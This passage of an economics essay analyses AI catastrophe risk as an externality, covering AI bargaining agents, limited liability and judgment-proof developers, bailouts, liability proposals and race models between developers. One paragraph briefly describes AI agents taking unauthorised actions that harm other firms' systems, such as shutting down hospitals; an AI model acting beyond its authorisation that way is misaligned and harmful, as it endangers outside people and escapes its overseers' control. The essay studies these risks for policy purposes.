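AI itself might lower the transaction costs of large-scale bargaining. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that negotiates with millions of other agents according to that person's preferences. For example, a delivery truck's agent could pay a family whose child has asthma for the right to drive past their house, or reroute the truck if that were cheaper. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

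Agents like these would restore the conditions that fail because of the cost of finding people, negotiating and writing contracts. They might also help with hold-outs. In Krier's proposed bargaining clubs, each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single offer that pays everyone the same price. Asking for more therefore doesn't bring a bigger payment, but it might prevent a deal. If every member keeps a veto, though, the price has to satisfy the most demanding person. With billions of members, that price would probably be far too high, so the club would have to bind some people against their will.

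Faster negotiation doesn't remove the incentive to free-ride, because people could still tell their agents to understate what safety is worth to them. Mailath and Postlewaite's result doesn't depend on negotiation being slow or expensive. Krier accepts that society would still have to choose the starting rights, that poor people might sell theirs cheaply, and that people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Courts would still have to enforce the deals. Krier also makes an exception for discoveries that would let one person threaten civilisation, writing "This is not an externality to be bargained over!" and saying that preventing such threats is the state's job.

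The evidence on AI negotiators is still thin. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI agents bargained with each other as buyers and sellers, and users with weaker agents could lose significant amounts of money to stronger ones. This would be a particular problem when the public bargains with developers, who might have better agents. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests agents that negotiate contracts with each other, and describes their ability to write and carry out their own terms as largely unexplored.

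### Governments and the small number of developers

Governments already act for large groups of people. Coase called the government a kind of "super-firm" because it can give orders where a company would have to make contracts. A government can tax everyone, which stops free-riding within the country, and it can inspect developers and punish those that break their promises. It can also protect future generations if voters want it to. Neeman shows that an authority may need very little coercion to reach an efficient outcome if the law divides the right between the two sides. For AI, this could mean letting developers impose risk up to some limit and requiring public consent for anything beyond it.

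Coase warned that officials are fallible and subject to political pressure, so regulation isn't always an improvement. Even a well-run government would count mainly its own citizens. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a U.S. government that counted only their deaths would leave out about 96 per cent of the total. Countries therefore have a reason to free-ride on one another's precautions, and, as Galiani points out, no authority above them can enforce a deal.

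A commenter on *What if we just didn't build AGI*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from taking reckless risks, but that each would need to be much more convinced of the danger to do so while competing with the other. The commenter also thinks that if the United States slowed down alone, its lead would shrink, leaving less time for caution later, when it might matter more.

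The small number of developers makes bargaining easier because the public, or a government acting for it, would have only a few companies to find, negotiate with and monitor. But there would still be billions of people on the other side, and each developer could still hold out for a larger payment. Developers could also make agreements among themselves, but they would be bargaining over their own profits and losses, and nobody would represent the other victims.

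### Whether developers' own survival makes them careful

One objection, made on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that extinction is not an ordinary externality because it would kill the developers too. On this view, AI companies already have strong reasons to avoid it, and the greater danger is that nobody can predict what advanced AI will do.

A developer's staff and owners bear a tiny share of the loss from extinction. Suppose a developer has 10,000 staff and is worth $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost its staff $100 billion and its owners $1 trillion in wealth. The total loss to the world, counting only lives, is $80 quadrillion, so the staff and owners bear about one part in 73,000. With these losses in the worked example's formula, including the staff's lives raises the firm's best spending from $4.7 billion to about $6.1 billion. The best amount for society is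 about $168 billion.

Counting the owners' lives could make a much larger difference. If 10 million people held shares and managers gave full weight to each of their lives, not just to their profits, the loss borne by the firm and its owners would rise to about $101 trillion and the firm's best spending to about $71 billion. Others would still bear about 99.9 per cent of the total loss.

However, a small share of the loss doesn't by itself prove that developers will be reckless. An employee risks only one life, but also gets only one person's share of any new medicines that AI helps to discover. Suppose someone bears a fraction a of the catastrophe's total loss, L, and pays a fraction b of the cost of precautions. They will want the level of spending, s, that minimises

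b × s + p(s) × a × L

where p(s) is the probability of the catastrophe, as before. If a equals b, the answer is the same as society's, even if both are one in 8 billion. This is roughly the case for the medical benefits that everyone gives up when AI is delayed.

When a firm pays for more testing and loses sales as a result, its people pay most of the private cost but would bear only one part in 73,000 of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose an executive can earn an extra $1 million by skipping a test, and this raises the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $1,000 to the executive and $8 trillion to the world. Even if the executive valued their own life at $1 billion, their expected loss would be $100,000, so they would still gain by skipping the test. A selfish executive would refuse if skipping it raised the risk enough, because they would die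 too, but this limit on recklessness is far too weak. Competition can weaken it further if a rival would take the same risk anyway.

Ignorance is a separate problem from externalities. A developer that doesn't know its model is dangerous will not be careful just because its staff could die. But some leaders believe the danger is large and continue anyway. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Continuing despite such an estimate suggests that the prospect of dying in a catastrophe isn't enough to make a developer stop. It doesn't prove that Anthropic ignores other people's losses, since someone might accept the risk because they expect AI to bring everyone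 enormous benefits.

The objection also has little force for survivable catastrophes, because the people at the developer may not be among the victims. Pinter describes how AI agents could harm people outside the firm that uses them, either by taking unauthorised actions that affect other companies' systems or through a failure at one firm that spreads through systems many firms share. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in another country, patients could die while the developer's staff were in no danger. The staff might still care about those patients, but self-interest would give them a reason to prevent the harm only if the company expected to lose money or customers because of it.

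## Losses larger than the firm that causes them

A developer can't pay more than it has, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is worth. If courts made developers pay for all the harm their models did, other people's losses would become the developer's own without anyone having to bargain with it, but only up to what it could pay.

### How bankruptcy caps the loss

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but no more. If a company owes more than it owns, its creditors and victims divide what is left but can't claim the shareholders' savings or houses. Without this rule, few people would invest in a large company, because one accident could ruin them. But the rule also means that shareholders stop losing money once the company is bankrupt, however much the damage grows.

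Shavell worked out what this does to safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it could be made to owe. If the firm is worth W and an accident would cost L, the firm chooses its safety spending, s, to minimise

s + p(s) × (the smaller of W and L)

As long as L is below W, the firm faces the same sum as society and takes the right amount of care. Once L exceeds W, the firm behaves as if the loss were only W.

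The $1 trillion firm in the worked example therefore spends $4.7 billion whether the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion. That is the right amount for society only if the loss is $1 trillion, and each tenfold increase in the loss adds about $33 billion to what society should spend.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has applied this argument to AI developers. Ball calls himself a "regulation sceptic" and was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes him describing catastrophic risks as externalities "often dwarfing the balance sheet of any individual firm". In Ball's example, someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company would be insolvent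 long before it had paid for the damage, so Ball sees little incentive for it to spend money today on preventing such an attack.

Baker replies that the incentive is large but smaller than it should be. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, society's expected loss is $500 million. Baker assumes that a $400 billion claim would be enough to bankrupt the company, because much of its value is goodwill. On that assumption, the company's own expected loss is $40 million. If the curve has the same shape as in the worked example, the company would spend $13.3 million on prevention, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million.

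Baker's figure for the company is probably too low. Its owners would lose the full $800 billion in a bankruptcy, including the goodwill, so their expected loss is $80 million and the company would do best to spend about $19 million. The $400 billion is closer to what the victims could collect. A company's market value is a reasonable measure of its incentive to be careful, because it includes the future profits its owners would lose, but it can greatly overstate what victims would receive.

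### Which disasters the firm tries to prevent

The cap also changes which risks a firm works on. Suppose a $1 trillion firm could cause two kinds of disaster. One has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would cost $500 billion, and the other has a 1 per cent chance and would cost $100 trillion. As before, each $10 billion spent on either risk halves it.

| | $500 billion disaster | $100 trillion disaster |
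|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to society | $25 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss to the firm | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| Saving to society from the first dollar of prevention | $1.73 | $69 |
| Saving to the firm from the first dollar of prevention | $1.73 | $0.69 |
| Best spending for society | $7.9 billion | $61 billion |
| Best spending for the firm | $7.9 billion | nothing |

The firm spends the right amount on the smaller disaster and nothing on the larger one, even though the larger accounts for almost 98 per cent of society's expected losses. Such a firm could have a big safety department and a good record with ordinary accidents while neglecting the worst risks. Total safety spending is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer is taking enough care.

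The firm also has little reason to limit the damage from a catastrophe. If a $100 trillion catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening, a plan that would halve the damage is worth $1 trillion to society in expectation, but nothing to a firm that would go bankrupt either way. The firm still benefits from lowering the probability, because that makes bankruptcy less likely.

Having limited assets can also push a firm to spend more on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes an argument by the economist Randolph Beard that such a firm gets a kind of discount on safety, because if the accident happens anyway, the firm would otherwise have lost that money to the victims. In theory, the firm could even take too much care. But the discount is proportional to the chance of the accident, so it hardly matters for rare catastrophes. In the worked example, it raises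 the firm's best level of safety spending by less than $0.2 billion.

### Gambling when a company is close to failure

Owners who have little left to lose can gain from risks that lose money on average. Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion and debts of $90 billion, so its owners' stake is worth $10 billion. It can start a project with an even chance of gaining $40 billion or losing $60 billion. The project loses $10 billion on average, but the owners end up with either $50 billion or nothing, an average of $25 billion. On average, the owners gain $15 billion and the lenders lose $25 billion.

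Lenders can protect themselves by charging higher interest or forbidding risky projects in the loan contract, but the potential victims of an AI catastrophe have no contract with the developer. Suppose a developer is about to run out of money, and skipping a month of tests would raise its chance of winning $100 billion of business from 10 to 30 per cent but add a 1 per cent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The owners gain $20 billion on average from the better odds. The added risk costs them at most $1 billion on average, because they can lose no more than the $100 billion they hope to win, but it costs society $50 billion on average.

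The danger of bankruptcy can make firms more careful as well as less. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of an accident or because its profits are too low. A firm that mainly fears an accident may take more care than society would want, since its owners would lose all their future profits. A firm that mainly fears low profits takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts, because safety spending makes failure more likely.

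Trout thinks AI start-ups are more like the second kind, because they spend their investors' money quickly and falling behind rivals threatens them more immediately than a rare disaster does. Trout also cites studies in which companies with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. These findings fit the theory, though a company short of cash might cut its safety budget without deliberately gambling.

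### What developers are worth and what they could destroy

Anthropic's value has risen very fast. Trout put it at about $60 billion in 2025, and by May 2026 a funding round had valued it at $965 billion (The Hallucination HQ, *Anthropic is almost worth a trillion*, 2026). The company went public on 19 November 2026. Its shares closed that day 17 per cent above the offer price, making it worth roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By 4 December the shares were about 45 per cent above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026), which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

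Trout puts OpenAI's value at $300 billion in March 2025. The company has continued to lose money, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were each worth trillions of dollars in 2025 and earn large profits from other businesses.

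*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Valued at $10 million a life, those deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion.

| Loss | Size | Most that a $2.2 trillion firm could bear |
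|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | all of it |
| Ball's cyberattack | $5 trillion | 44% |
| One million deaths | $10 trillion | 22% |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 14% |
| Catastrophe in the worked example | $100 trillion | 2.2% |
| Deaths of all Americans | $3.3 quadrillion | 0.07% |

The largest AI developers are now worth enough to have a strong financial reason to prevent a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, if courts would hold them responsible. But they could pay only a small part of the cost of a pandemic.

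A firm has more incentive to spend on safety as its value rises. In the worked example, a firm worth $60 billion spends nothing on safety, one worth $965 billion spends about $4 billion and one worth $2.2 trillion spends about $16 billion. Even $16 billion is less than a quarter of what would be best for society. If the share price fell to a third of its current level, the best amount for the firm to spend would drop back to almost nothing. If investors value developers more highly because their models are becoming more powerful, the possible losses may be growing too.

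### Evidence from polluters and oil producers

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 U.S. Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Some lower courts already applied a similar rule, so parent companies gained new protection in only some parts of the country. Akey and Appel compared changes in emissions at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with changes at other subsidiaries. The new protection raised toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent. The plants probably invested less in reducing pollution, since they didn't seem to be producing more.

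Judson Boomhower studied a change in the other direction in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Unplugged old oil wells can contaminate groundwater, and a small producer can escape the cost by going bankrupt. Texas began requiring producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee that pays for some of the clean-up if the producer doesn't. The rule reached producers at different times, which let Boomhower separate its effects from other changes in the industry.

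Roughly one in twenty producers left the industry straight away. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smaller producers pumped slightly less oil, while the largest fifth, which produced most of the oil, carried on as before. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply.

Both studies support Shavell's basic prediction that firms take less care when they can avoid paying for the harm they do. The result about parent companies may apply directly to AI because some developers belong to larger groups. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Alphabet, and a court that held a subsidiary liable might not be able to make the parent pay.

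The size of the effects is harder to apply to AI. Toxic emissions and leaking wells are common, and regulators can count them, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The large Texan producers could already afford to clean up their wells, so they didn't change their output. Large AI developers can likewise afford to pay for ordinary accidents, but a $100 trillion catastrophe would put even the richest company in the world in the position of a small oil producer, unable to pay for the damage it caused.

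A bond works well for oil wells because the clean-up costs are fairly predictable and small enough for a guarantor to cover, but no guarantor could cover a $100 trillion loss from an AI catastrophe.

### Trout's case that other problems matter more

In 2024, Trout argued that the main problem with developers' incentives was judgment-proofness, meaning that they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. By 2025 Trout no longer thought so, a conclusion that "came as a surprise". Trout tested whether developers could survive paying $20 billion in damages, which is about the most insurance coverage any company can buy, even by combining several policies.

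The large listed companies could easily have survived a $20 billion loss, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought that a loss of that size would probably bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere, whose assets are mostly ideas and staff who can leave. Anthropic and OpenAI might have survived by raising more money, though OpenAI's investors could also have rushed to sell. xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and a very expensive supercomputer.

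Trout's intuition is that neither Musk nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. On this view, the race for market share, overconfidence and the fact that safety research also benefits rivals explain more of the underinvestment in safety than bankruptcy does.

The test shows that insurance can do little about this problem for the largest developers. If a $1 trillion firm somehow had another $20 billion at stake, its best spending in the worked example would rise by only about $0.3 billion. But the $20 billion figure comes from the limits of the insurance market, not from an estimate of the damage AI could do. Hurricane Katrina cost six times as much, and Covid-19 cost the United States 800 times as much. A company can easily pass Trout's test and still be judgment-proof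 for any catastrophe on that scale.

Anthropic would now pass too, because $20 billion is about 1 per cent of its value. This strengthens Trout's argument about moderate disasters but leaves his argument about larger ones almost unchanged.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, recommends that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes. The company didn't fund the research, but it sells insurance for AI and could benefit from that policy. This conflict of interest matters less for the solvency test, which uses publicly available numbers and weakens one of the usual arguments for compulsory insurance.

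Trout's wider point is harder to dismiss. Shavell's model assumes that a firm calculates its losses and responds to them. If developers' leaders care mainly about winning the race, raising the cap on those losses may not change much. A leader who underestimates the risk will also spend too little on safety even with unlimited liability, and the cap then lowers spending further.

### When a company expects a rescue

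Bankruptcy caps the owners' loss at the value of the company, and a government rescue could lower it further. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that a government can't credibly promise to let an essential industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. Companies that expect a rescue have less reason to avoid the risks that could make one necessary. Banks that were "too big to fail" before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual example.

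Suppose the owners of a $1 trillion developer think there is an even chance that a rescue would let them keep half of their money. Their expected loss if a catastrophe happens falls from $1 trillion to $750 billion. In the worked example, the firm's best spending drops from $4.7 billion to about $0.6 billion. The drop is steep because $750 billion is just above the expected loss at which the firm would spend nothing.

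The terms of the rescue matter a lot. Shareholders would have as much to lose as before if the government saved the company's technology and data centres but wiped out their shares. Lenders might still worry less about the risk if they expected to be repaid. Help can also take less obvious forms, such as cheap loans, government contracts or emergency services that the company doesn't pay for.

Trout thinks a government rescue is becoming more likely because U.S. administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as essential to national security and the economy. But the public might demand punishment instead, as it did after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which led to stricter regulation and slowed the industry's growth. The companies responsible for the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill relied on the government's emergency response but appear to have received little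 lasting help. Developers can't be sure of a rescue, but even a moderate chance of one weakens their incentive to guard against a catastrophe.

### Proposals to raise the cap

Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. They would then have a reason to monitor one another. Five firms worth $1 trillion each could pay at most $5 trillion. In the worked example, they would spend about $28 billion on safety if they acted as a single firm. The amount available would probably be smaller in practice, because an AI catastrophe would lower the value of every company in the group.

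The U.S. nuclear industry already has a similar arrangement, in which all the operators contribute if one has an accident that costs more than its own insurance covers. Trout points out that, even so, the operators didn't set up an effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island.

Courts could also act before a catastrophe happens. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggests that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer should pay extra damages to reflect the larger risk. Weil accepts that this fails if no such accident comes before the catastrophe.

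Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government a compulsory fee before each large training run, based on the run's estimated risk. Because the fee is paid in advance, it could work even for the risk of extinction. In Trout's example, a firm that took no precautions would owe $2 trillion, more than it is worth. If it spent $71 billion on safety, the fee would fall to about $14 billion, so the firm would choose the level of safety that is best for society. This result depends on the government knowing the true risk, which Trout suggests finding by surveying experts and paying them in a way that rewards honest answers.

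## Shared risk and the race between developers

The worked example has so far included only one developer. In reality, several companies could cause the same catastrophe, and it would hurt all of them whoever caused it. Each company benefits when the others are careful, but may lose business if it is more careful than they are.

### Safety as a public good

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, meaning that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others, and nobody can keep others from enjoying it. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. It should add up what the last dollar of spending is worth to each person who benefits, and stop when the total falls to a dollar:

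(benefit to person 1) + (benefit to person 2) + … = $1

A firm that decides alone counts only its own term in this sum. Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each and would all lose everything in a catastrophe, and that a dollar of safety spending lowers the risk equally whoever spends it. In the worked example, a $1 trillion firm wants $4.7 billion of safety spending, whoever pays for it. Once the five have spent that much between them, another dollar would reduce each firm's expected loss by less than a dollar, so they all stop at the total one of them would have spent alone.

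If the five firms acted as one, they would spend the $28 billion calculated earlier, which would leave a risk of 0.29 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent. The gap in spending grows with the number of firms. Ten developers would still spend a total of $4.7 billion if each decided alone, but $38 billion if they decided together. If one of them were worth $2.2 trillion, it would spend $16 billion and the others would spend nothing, because $16 billion already buys more safety than they would pay for on their own.

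### When the least careful firm sets the risk

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that free-riding depends on how individual efforts combine. He imagined an island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the least careful resident determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer called this a "weakest link" problem.

If AI safety worked like this, the five developers would have no reason to free-ride, because a firm that spent less than the others would raise the risk to itself by the full amount. All five could therefore settle at $4.7 billion each, which is also what they would choose together. But they could equally settle at nothing, because no firm gains by spending more than the rest. One weak firm can also make the others' spending useless, as a developer worth $500 billion would do in the worked example by spending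 nothing.

The risk from AI probably lies between these two cases. Suppose each of five developers has a 0.4 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, for a total of about 2 per cent. If four of them eliminated their share, the total would fall to 0.4 per cent, and only the fifth could reduce it further. As most developers become more careful, the remaining risk depends more on the least careful one.

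### A price for being first

Free-riding would make developers spend too little on safety even if they didn't compete with each other. Competition gives them another reason to underspend, because a developer that slows down may lose the market to a rival. Most models of this race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that paper, teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and caution slows them down, so a team may give up some safety to improve its chance of winning, even though a disaster would hurt everyone.

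In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the race comes from competition and how much from each firm ignoring the risk it creates for the others. The model places three developers in the 18-month scenario from Gan's earlier work on computing power. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, while safety research always gets 5 per cent. Slower progress helps because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new level of capability.

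A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its chances. Each tries to maximise

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (B + Π × chance of winning)

where T is the number of months it takes to arrive, r is the monthly discount rate, Π is the prize and B is what the developer is worth without it.

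Another month of delay reduces this payoff by a fraction r because the money comes later, and by a further fraction κ(N − 1)π/N because the developer is less likely to win. Here N is the number of developers, and π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain together. κ is the contest's sensitivity to a head start, and each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ.

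The delay makes only that developer's own models safer, and they account for one Nth of the hazard. The developer therefore compares its costs with one Nth of V, the amount by which a month's delay would lower the total hazard if every developer delayed. Multiplying both sides by N shows that it accepts another month only if V is greater than

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

If all the developers decided together, they would count only the first term, r. The second term arises because each developer ignores the risk it imposes on its rivals, and the third comes from the contest for the prize. In Gan's main example there are three developers, r is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The three terms are then 0.25, 0.50 and 7.5 per cent a month, so a racing developer waits only if V is at least 8.3 per cent. Developers acting together would wait for any month that saved more than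 0.25 per cent.

| | Needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the risk it creates, but the contest remains | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each still ignores the risk to rivals | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
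| One common rule for all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the developers' own combined payoff and ignores everyone else's losses. The race therefore leads developers to take far more risk than is good even for them. But the model also omits the income developers earn during development and the benefits customers would get from better AI, so it understates what would be lost by nearly halting research. If the common rule could delay AI by at most 12 months, it would reduce the risk only to 47 per cent.

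### Why the split depends on the order

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if developers first count all the risk they create, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards brings only 39 per cent of the improvement.

The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the risk it creates needs three times as much safety benefit to justify any cost of delay, including the cost of falling behind. Once it counts all of its own risk, the contest adds only 2.5 per cent a month to the safety benefit it requires, instead of 7.5. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 per cent of the improvement to the contest, but there is no single correct split.

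The speed of the race is an assumption. Gan sets κ so that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research. At that speed, a month of delay is worth 8.3 per cent. The other two terms account for only 0.75 per cent, so the contest term must account for the rest. If developers actually hurry because they are overconfident or fear losing to China, the contest term would include those effects too. With κ half as large, developers would put only 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 49 per cent.

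The 75 per cent risk is an assumption too. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the contest accounts for an average of 44 per cent of the improvement. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because developers would move faster than that even without a contest. The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. If it made none, delay would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and a common rule wouldn't slow development.

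### Racing at an expected loss

A firm might join a race that it expects to lose money on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rivals that can each deploy a very powerful AI first. Let q be the probability that the AI is safe, V its value, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

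deploying first: q × V − (1 − q) × D − I

waiting: −(1 − q) × D

Each rival bears the cost of a catastrophe no matter which of them deploys the AI, so that cost doesn't affect the choice between deploying first and letting the other side deploy. For example, suppose the AI is worth $500 billion, costs $100 billion to deploy and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $10 trillion. Deploying first loses $650 billion on average, but letting the other side deploy loses $1 trillion, so both sides rush to deploy. If the catastrophe cost twice as much, deploying first would still be better by $350 billion. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AI values at which rivals rush to deploy despite an expected loss. With these numbers, it runs from about $111 billion to $1.2 trillion.

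Fear of a catastrophe can speed up the race. Suppose each side believes its own AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe but its rival's only 85 per cent. Both can believe this, though at most one can be right about being safer. Waiting now costs $1.5 trillion on average instead of $1 trillion, which adds $500 billion to the perceived benefit of deploying first. This extra incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe.

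Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of winning is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI while building it.

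The weak point of the suicide region is its assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would get zero, which is much better than losing $650 billion. By design, the paper covers a race that has already started and in which neither side expects the other to stop.

### When danger makes rivals slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model rivals that react to each other and find that a race can stop if the danger is great enough. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, and either can pause. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, and it would end both firms' profits.

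If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and a lower discount rate both make restraint easier to sustain.

Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if they raced but by only 2 per cent if they advanced no faster than safety knowledge. The slower pace is then better for both only if racing carries a risk of more than about 2 per cent a year. AI companies may hope for much faster growth than this, in which case it would take a higher risk to make them slow down.

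The two models disagree about whether danger deters a race because they make different assumptions about what a firm can achieve by waiting. In the suicide region of Gan's model, waiting achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that overtakes a paused rival raises the risk to itself, so the rival's pause gives it a reason to stop too. The risk in their model depends on whichever firm is further ahead, so one firm's pause does little good if the other carries on. Gan instead adds up the risks from every developer.

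Their result also depends on firms being able to see each other's progress. If a firm can hide its best models for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had found that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. But in their model each team chooses its level of caution only once. A team can use what it knows to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but it can't respond later if a rival breaks its word.

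### Letting a rival go first

Competition can also make a company wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI product immediately or test it privately first. An early release shows whether the product is safe. The rival also learns something about its own product, since AI companies build their models in similar ways and may share the same flaws. A firm that waits gets this information without releasing its own product, but the firm that goes first wins a larger share of the market if both products are safe.

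When the chance of an unsafe product is low, both firms may release too early. At higher levels of danger, too few release early, because each would prefer the other's release to serve as the experiment. When the danger is higher still, neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated. In the paper, "too early" and "too few" are relative to the choice that would maximize the firms' combined profits. If a catastrophe would do enough harm to other people, society is usually better off when nobody releases early, so the reluctance to go first may help.

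This limits the claim that competition always speeds companies up. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. A rival could learn from an AI system that helped criminals attack a few hospitals, but not from one that killed everybody. The incentive to wait therefore matters most for survivable catastrophes, and it weakens as the advantage of being first grows.

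### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a simplified race. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did.

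The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied won 50 each. But a player who won or tied could lose everything they had earned. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group.

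Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. Participants did choose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later.

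In one analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that one company's recklessness encourages another's. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way if the rival had played Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and don't establish cause and effect.

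The experiment also left out the shared risk, because a player who took too many chances could lose only their own earnings. It therefore tests whether competition makes people accept danger to themselves, not whether they free-ride on each other's caution. Since every participant had a rival, it also can't show how much more safely they would have played without one.

### Fewer developers

If rivalry between developers raises the risk, having fewer of them might lower it. In Gan's model, two developers put 11 per cent of their computing power into research and create a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe. With three developers the risk is 75 per cent, and with four or five it is 81 per cent. These figures assume that an extra developer adds competition but no danger of its own. If each new developer also brings its own risk, developers may race less hard once there are more than three, but the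 total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. UChicago News reports that when there are few competitors, extra resources may make AI safer because firms have enough for both speed and caution. Limiting computing power could therefore make AI less safe when only a few firms compete. The researchers also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety first, since private firms might respond by being more careful.

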